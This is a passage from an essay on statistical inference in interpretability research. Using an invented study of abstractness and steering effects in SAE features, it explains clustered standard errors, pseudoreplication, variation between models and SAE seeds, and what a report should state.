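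The best families come from the way the researcher collected the concepts. If someone chose 200 topics and then listed 80 concepts for each, the topics are the natural families. Didenko and colleagues cite an argument by Abadie and others that the grouping should follow the sampling procedure, not merely the presence of correlation. When the concepts are all the features in a dictionary, there is no such procedure, so the researcher has to group them by direction, by joint activity or by both. The researcher must not use the measured effects to choose the grouping, and should fix it before running the test.

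Cameron and Miller (2025) note in *Spatially Correlated Data* that the standard error depends on whether the products xᵢeᵢ are correlated. A researcher can check this by averaging xᵢeᵢ × xⱼeⱼ over pairs of features at each level of cosine similarity. If the average is clearly positive for pairs with similarities down to 0.3, say, then families that include only pairs above 0.7 are too narrow.

Small correlations between families are easy to overlook and can add up. Suppose the 200 families fall into 20 broad topics of ten families each, and features from different families in the same topic have a product of only 0.02. Each feature then shares a topic with about 737 features from other families, in addition to the 81 others in its own family. The design effect rises from 9.1 to about 24, and the p-value from 0.03 to 0.19. Grouping by topic would account for these correlations, but 20 groups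 are too few for reliable cluster-robust standard errors.

Because of this trade-off, it makes sense to repeat the test with several groupings, from narrow to broad, and report all the intervals. If the standard error stops growing as the families become broader, the narrower grouping has probably captured most of the dependence. If it is still growing when only 50 families are left, the data can't show how precise the correlation is, and the widest interval is the safest one to report. Econometricians have formal tests for comparing a narrow grouping with a broader one that contains it.

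## What a result from one model supports, and how to report it

With 200 families of moderately similar features, the correlation of 0.05 between abstractness and effect had a p-value of about 0.03 and a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.096. Whether that interval is wide enough depends on the claim.

| Claim | What changes if someone repeats the study | Variation the interval must include |
|---|---|---|
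| In this dictionary, features for abstract concepts have slightly larger effects | the texts used to measure the effects | measurement error |
| Other concepts in this model follow the same pattern | the concepts | also the choice of concepts |
| Other SAEs trained on this model would show it | the SAE | also differences between SAEs |
| Language models in general show it | the model, and with it the SAE | also differences between models |

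The interval from 0.004 to 0.096 includes uncertainty from the choice of concepts, but not from the choice of SAE or model. It can support a claim about other concepts in the same model, but it is too narrow for a claim about other SAEs or other models.

### The fixed-effect fallacy and pseudoreplication

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark criticised a common mistake in language experiments. Researchers tested many people on a few words, and their statistics allowed for differences between people but not between words. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells a thought experiment that Clark took from an earlier paper by Coleman. Suppose people are equally good at some task with nouns and with verbs. One researcher draws a random set of each, happens to get easy nouns, and finds that people do significantly better on nouns. Another draws different words and finds that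 people do significantly better on verbs.

Both results would hold up with new participants, and more participants would make both p-values smaller, but neither result is true of nouns and verbs in general. A researcher treats a factor as fixed if the claim concerns only the cases tested, and as random if those cases stand for a larger population. The two researchers treated words as fixed when they calculated their p-values, but then drew conclusions about nouns and verbs in general, which requires treating words as random. Clark called this mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy.

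In an across-concept test, the researcher tests thousands of concepts in one model, so the standard error accounts only for differences between concepts, not between models. Someone who ran the same test on another model could find a significant correlation in the opposite direction.

Factors that a test ignores can change its result by much more than the margin of error. Ball and colleagues asked GPT-4 to count the word "mango" in lists of 20 words. It was right in 48.2% of 500 trials, and the usual formula gives a margin of error of 4.4 percentage points. When they put the list before the question instead of after it, GPT-4 was right in 76.2% of trials. When they kept the original wording but used lists of "airedale" and "aspidistra", it was right in 29.6%. The formula allows only for differences between lists of the same kind, so it gives a lower bound on the uncertainty about how well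 GPT-4 counts. Likewise, the width of the interval from 0.004 to 0.096 is a lower bound on the uncertainty of a claim about language models in general.

The ecologist Stuart Hurlbert described a closely related mistake in 1984 and named it pseudoreplication. It means testing for a treatment effect when the treatment hasn't been replicated or the replicates aren't independent. In one of his examples, a researcher compares how fast leaves decay on a lake floor by putting eight bags of leaves at one spot 1 metre deep and eight at one spot 10 metres deep. This experiment can show that leaves decay at different rates in those two spots. But any two spots differ in many ways, so the researcher needs several spots at each depth to show an effect of depth. Extra bags at the same spot only make the measurement of that spot more precise.

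For a claim about models in general, thousands of concepts from one model count as one observation, however precise that observation is.

### Adding the variation between models

Suppose the true correlation between abstractness and effect varies from model to model with a standard deviation of τ. If a researcher tests M models and each estimate has a within-model standard error of s, the standard error of the average is

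√((τ² + s²) / M)

In the invented dictionary, the effective number of concepts was about 1,800, so s is about 1/√1,800, or 0.024. We assume τ is 0.04. With one model, the standard error is √(0.04² + 0.024²), or about 0.047, and the 95% interval for the average over models runs from about −0.04 to 0.14. Testing more concepts reduces s but not τ, so even with infinitely many concepts, the interval would run from −0.03 to 0.13.

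The value of 0.04 is an assumption, and other values lead to very different intervals:

| Assumed τ | Interval with one model | Interval with one model and infinitely many concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.004 to 0.096 | no uncertainty |
| 0.02 | −0.01 to 0.11 | 0.01 to 0.09 |
| 0.04 | −0.04 to 0.14 | −0.03 to 0.13 |
| 0.10 | −0.15 to 0.25 | −0.15 to 0.25 |

A τ of 0.01 is enough for the interval to include zero. A researcher can't tell which row is right from one model, however they analyze its 16,384 features, because estimating the spread between models requires at least two. They can borrow a value of τ from studies that measured similar correlations in several models, but should say that the interval depends on it.

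With several models, the researcher can estimate from the data how much the correlation varies between models. Suppose eight models give correlations with an average of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.047. The standard error is 0.047/√8, or about 0.017, and a t-test on the eight correlations gives p ≈ 0.02 and an interval from 0.01 to 0.09. This p-value is much larger than the original 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, but it is the one relevant to a claim about language models in general. With the same average and standard deviation, five models would give a p-value of 0.08, and six would give one just below 0.05.

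Spreading the same number of concepts over several models also gives a more precise estimate. Testing the equivalent of 1,800 independent concepts in one model gives a standard error of 0.047. Testing 225 in each of eight models gives about 0.027, provided that each model gets different concepts.

If all eight models get the same concepts, the researcher risks Clark's original mistake, because an unusual choice of concepts may shift every model's correlation in the same direction. Clark's remedy was to run the test twice, once over people and once over words, and combine the two F statistics (here, the squares of the t-values):

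min F′ = F₁F₂ / (F₁ + F₂)

In the example, the test over models gives an F of about 9.1, with a p-value of 0.02. This result supports a claim about other models, but only for these concepts. If using the same concepts in every model leaves the error from selecting them as large as it was in one model, the test over concepts gives an F of 4.5. Combining the two tests then gives a value of about 3.0, with a p-value of about 0.09, which is the worst case.

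Related models may also resemble one another, as features in a family do. If the eight models came from two companies, four from each, and the correlations measured in models from the same company were themselves correlated at 0.5, the eight would count as only about three independent models after adjusting for the design effect.

### SAEs trained again on the same model

Before looking at other models, a researcher can check whether the result depends on the particular SAE. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and varied only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. To compare two SAEs, they matched their features one-to-one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the feature directions. They counted a feature as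 shared only if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

By this standard, two SAEs with about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of them, and two with about 33,000 features for Pythia-160M shared 42%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

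Features without a counterpart had lower interpretability scores on average, but some were easy to describe. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 to it and fired on fragments of words. A study that used this feature to represent a concept could have found no good feature for that concept after a new training run.

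Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, report much higher agreement. They also paired the features of two SAEs one to one, but used only the feature directions and averaged the cosine similarities of all pairs:

consistency = (|cos₁| + |cos₂| + … + |cosₙ|) / n

For TopK SAEs, the average was 0.82 in Pythia-160M and 0.79 in Gemma 2 2B.

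The figures of 30% and 0.80 measure different things. Suppose 60 of 100 pairs have a similarity of 0.95 and the other 40 have 0.60. The average is 0.81, but only 60% of the pairs pass a cut-off of 0.7, and fewer would pass if the encoder weights also had to match.

The SAEs also differed. Song and colleagues used dictionaries of 16,384 and 65,536 features, and Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries. Song and colleagues also tried several sparsity levels and reported the level with the highest consistency. In Pythia-160M, this was 20 active features per token, the lowest they tried. That fits Paulo and Belrose's finding that overlap falls as more features are active.

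Song and colleagues credit good choices of architecture and training for the high consistency. Architecture can't be the whole explanation, because Paulo and Belrose's main results also come from TopK SAEs. The choice of measure probably isn't the whole explanation either. About 83% of Song and colleagues' pairs in Pythia-160M had a similarity of at least 0.58, so many would probably also have passed a cut-off of 0.7.

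The two studies disagree about which type of SAE is more stable. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap in ReLU SAEs than in TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2. Song and colleagues found a consistency of only 0.47 for ReLU SAEs in Pythia-160M, where many of the SAEs' features were rarely or never active. An SAE's type therefore doesn't establish that it is stable.

Common features were generally more stable across training runs. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M, the average similarity was 0.51 for the rarest group of features and 0.96 for the most common. This matters for a test of abstractness if the features for abstract concepts are more common than those for concrete concepts, because the data for concrete concepts would then depend more on the training run.

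Low overlap between dictionaries doesn't by itself cast doubt on the correlation of 0.05. Two dictionaries could share only 30% of their features and still show the same correlation, just as two different samples of people can give the same result. The direct check is to retrain the SAE with other seeds, repeat the whole procedure from the choice of features onwards, and report every correlation. Song and colleagues found that two or three runs were enough for a stable consistency score, but that score averages over thousands of features. Three correlations give only a very rough estimate of their spread. If they follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from half to six times the estimate.

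Published SAEs may not be independent runs. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope, DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, started from the same random seed. Two of these SAEs may therefore agree more than independent runs would. Even ten independent SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B would be evidence about only one model.

### Comparing features between models

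If different models learned the same features, a result from one would be a good guide to the others. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, tested a weaker idea, that features in different models have a similar arrangement even if the features themselves differ. The comparison had four steps:

1. They ran the same texts through two models and paired each feature in one SAE with the feature in the other whose activations correlated with it most strongly.
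2. They dropped features that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs that shared no keyword among their top five tokens, and cases where several features had the same partner. Typically about 20% of the pairs remained.
3. They compared the directions of the remaining features with SVCCA, which finds the combinations of coordinates in each model that correlate best across the pairs and averages those correlations.
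4. They paired the same features at random and recomputed the score to see what chance would give.

For a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and one of Gemma 2 9B, the score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. A second measure correlated the distances between features in one model with those in the other, much as Cowley and colleagues did for water and temperature. It gave 0.195, compared with 0.0004 for random pairings. The features that passed the filters are therefore arranged in clearly related ways in the two models, but the result provides little evidence about the 80% or so that were removed.

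The p-values in this study come from rearranging features within one pair of models. A low p-value means the chosen pairing fits better than random pairings of the same features. It doesn't measure whether the result would hold for a third model. The models in each pair were also closely related, such as two sizes of Pythia or two generations of Gemma, partly because the method requires models that split text into the same tokens.

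Country features scored 0.72 in two Pythia models, compared with 0.14 for random pairings. But in Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B they scored 0.39, compared with 0.17 for random pairings (p = 0.07). The Gemma comparison used only 21 features, so it is weak evidence of a real difference.

Similar arrangements make it more plausible that the correlation between abstractness and effect varies little between related models, but they don't measure that variation. Two models can arrange their features alike and still use them differently. In Duan's study of steering, feature properties helped to predict how consistently the features steered in three models, but hardly at all in Gemma 2 2B.

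### Studies that count runs or models

*Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates pseudoreplication in its own data, though the study doesn't use SAEs. Malhotra and colleagues trained four language models further on helpful answers, harmless answers or a mixture, and measured the shape of the cloud of activation vectors that 250 prompts produced. To see how much the shape depended on the prompts, they drew 64 subsamples of 160 prompts from each cloud. Two subsamples shared about 102 prompts on average. Treating the 64 subsamples as independent observations gave p-values far below 0.05 for differences between the training objectives at the end of training. Malhotra and colleagues consider this significance inflated and base their conclusions on effect sizes instead.

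In a separate analysis of the first training steps, they used training runs as the unit. A permutation test was impossible with one run per objective, because their statistic adds up the distances between the objectives and so stays the same however the three runs are relabeled. They therefore trained three runs per objective in three of the models and shuffled the labels among each model's nine runs. The p-values were 0.92, 0.93 and 0.998, so there was no sign that the objectives differed at this stage.

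With so few runs, the test could have missed a moderate difference. Its lowest possible p-value is about 0.004, because there are only 280 distinct ways to assign the labels. Malhotra and colleagues put it at about 0.0006, based on 1,680 ways, but swapping the names of two objectives doesn't change the statistic.

Another approach is to repeat a study in several models and report the result for each. Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026), in *Signatures of Semantic Search in the Activations of Large Language Models*, had five models list animals and compared steps where a model stayed within a category, such as sea animals, with steps where it switched to another. In every model, the next animal named had a lower probability at a switch (p < 0.0001). The study used 100 random seeds for each model and layer, but the seeds affected only the generated text, so they increased the number of animal lists,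 not the number of models.

Agreement among five models is modest evidence about models in general. If each model were equally likely to show a difference in either direction, all five would agree one time in 16, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.06. The five also weren't fully independent, since two were Gemma models and two were Llama models. Still, reporting each model's results separately makes exceptions visible. In three of four models, all but Qwen 2.5, switching depended more on running out of strongly active animals from the current category than on running out of animals in that category overall.

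### What is supposed to generalise

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that researchers should say which population of models a finding concerns and in what respect they expect it to hold there. He suggests five respects: a component in another model might do the same job, appear at the same stage of training, occupy the same position, connect to other components in the same way, or correspond to a similar region of the model's weights.

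Trott tested two of these respects on attention heads, the parts of a model that bring in information from other tokens. He looked for heads that attend mainly to the previous token in nine training runs of Pythia at each of four sizes. These heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps in all four sizes. The strength of their attention during training correlated at 0.99 on average between runs of the same size and at 0.95 between sizes. Their position was less consistent. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 in some runs and in layer 4 in others. Someone who studied only one run could not have seen that the layer was less consistent than the timing.

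The finding about abstractness could also carry over only partly to other models, which might show a positive correlation of a different size or only in later layers. A researcher who tests eight models should therefore decide beforehand whether the claim is about the correlation's sign, its size or the layer where it appears.

Trott's 36 models share one design and one set of training data, so they represent a narrow population. He also notes that the models available to researchers are not a representative sample of possible models. A t-test on eight models assumes they were drawn at random, but the researcher probably chose them because they were public and had SAEs. A conclusion limited to models of similar design and size is safer.

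### When one model is enough

Some claims are about only one model. If a company wants to know whether abstract concepts have larger effects in the model it has deployed, variation between models is irrelevant, and the interval from 0.004 to 0.096 may be the right one. Trott accepts that generalisation doesn't matter if the goal is to describe individual models, but argues that most interpretability research aims at more general findings.

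A claim about one deployed model may not apply to the next version, which is a different model. The company would have to repeat the test after each update or show that such results usually hold across updates. A claim about the model's concepts also should not depend on the random seed used to train the SAE that found them.

A result from one model can also disprove a general claim. For example, a reliable negative correlation between abstractness and effect size in one model would refute the theory that abstract concepts have larger effects in every language model.

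### When the test covers every feature

The invented study tested every feature in the dictionary, which raises the objection that a p-value makes no sense for a census. If a researcher draws n features at random from a dictionary of N, the ordinary standard error is too large, and the correct one is smaller by a factor of

√(1 − n/N)

The factor is 0.87 for a sample of 4,096 of the 16,384 features, and zero when all 16,384 are included. In that case, the correlation in this dictionary is 0.05, and there is no need to infer it from a sample.

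This objection is correct for a claim about these features alone. The remaining uncertainty comes from measurement, because the researcher estimated the effects from a sample of texts and the abstractness ratings from a sample of people. A bootstrap that redraws texts and raters but keeps the features fixed gives a suitable interval.

One defence of the p-value treats the dictionary as a sample from a process that could have produced other features, for example with another list of concepts or another training run. The standard error is then meant to estimate how much the correlation would vary if the process were repeated, so the researcher has to say what the process is. If it was choosing 200 topics and then concepts within each topic, resampling topics imitates repeating it. If it was training an SAE, each run produces a whole dictionary at once. The formula for independent features doesn't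 describe how much the correlation would vary between runs, and the researcher would need new runs to measure that.

The other defence uses randomisation, as in a permutation test, and doesn't need a larger population. The p-value then measures how unusual the real matching of ratings to effects is among all possible matchings, which is meaningful for a census.

This argument is strongest when the researcher assigned something at random, for example by tossing a coin for each feature to decide whether to steer it strongly or weakly. If strength makes no difference, every other set of tosses would have produced the same effects, so shuffling the strong and weak labels shows exactly which differences chance could have produced. Abstractness ratings aren't assigned at random, so shuffling them requires assuming that any feature could have received any rating. That is doubtful for features from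 the same family and for features with different firing rates. A low p-value then means only that the association between ratings and effects would be unusual under random shuffling.

The sampling view is more useful for most studies of concepts, because the researcher wants to draw conclusions about concepts beyond those tested. The randomisation view suits claims limited to one dictionary. Under either view, testing every feature in one dictionary does not provide evidence about other models.

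### What to report

A report on an across-concept test should state:

- whether the claim concerns these features, other concepts in the model, other SAEs or other models, and which population of models if it goes that far
- the model and its version, the layer, and the type, size, sparsity and seed of the SAE
- the rule that matched concepts to features, how well the features passed the checks, and how many concepts the study dropped
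- what one observation is, with separate counts of concepts, families, SAEs and models
- the effect size with its interval, and the smallest effect that would matter, chosen before the test
- the null hypothesis, how the p-value was computed and, for a permutation test, what was shuffled and how often
- which sources of variation the interval includes, and which it leaves out
- how the result changes after adjustment for likely confounders such as firing rate
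- how many other relations, layers and dictionaries the researcher tried
- the result for every SAE and every model separately, if there are several.

A report of the invented study might have said:

> Across 16,384 concepts, language models give more weight to abstract concepts than to concrete ones (p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰).

If adjusting for firing rate made little difference, as the example now assumes, a more accurate version would be:

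> In one SAE with 16,384 features, trained on one layer of Model A, steering had slightly larger effects for more abstract concepts (r = 0.05, 95% interval 0.004 to 0.096, p = 0.03, allowing for dependence within 200 families of features). Adjusting for firing rate made little difference. The whole interval lies below 0.1, the smallest correlation we had decided would matter. The interval does not account for variation between SAE training runs or between models, so the result may not hold in other language models.
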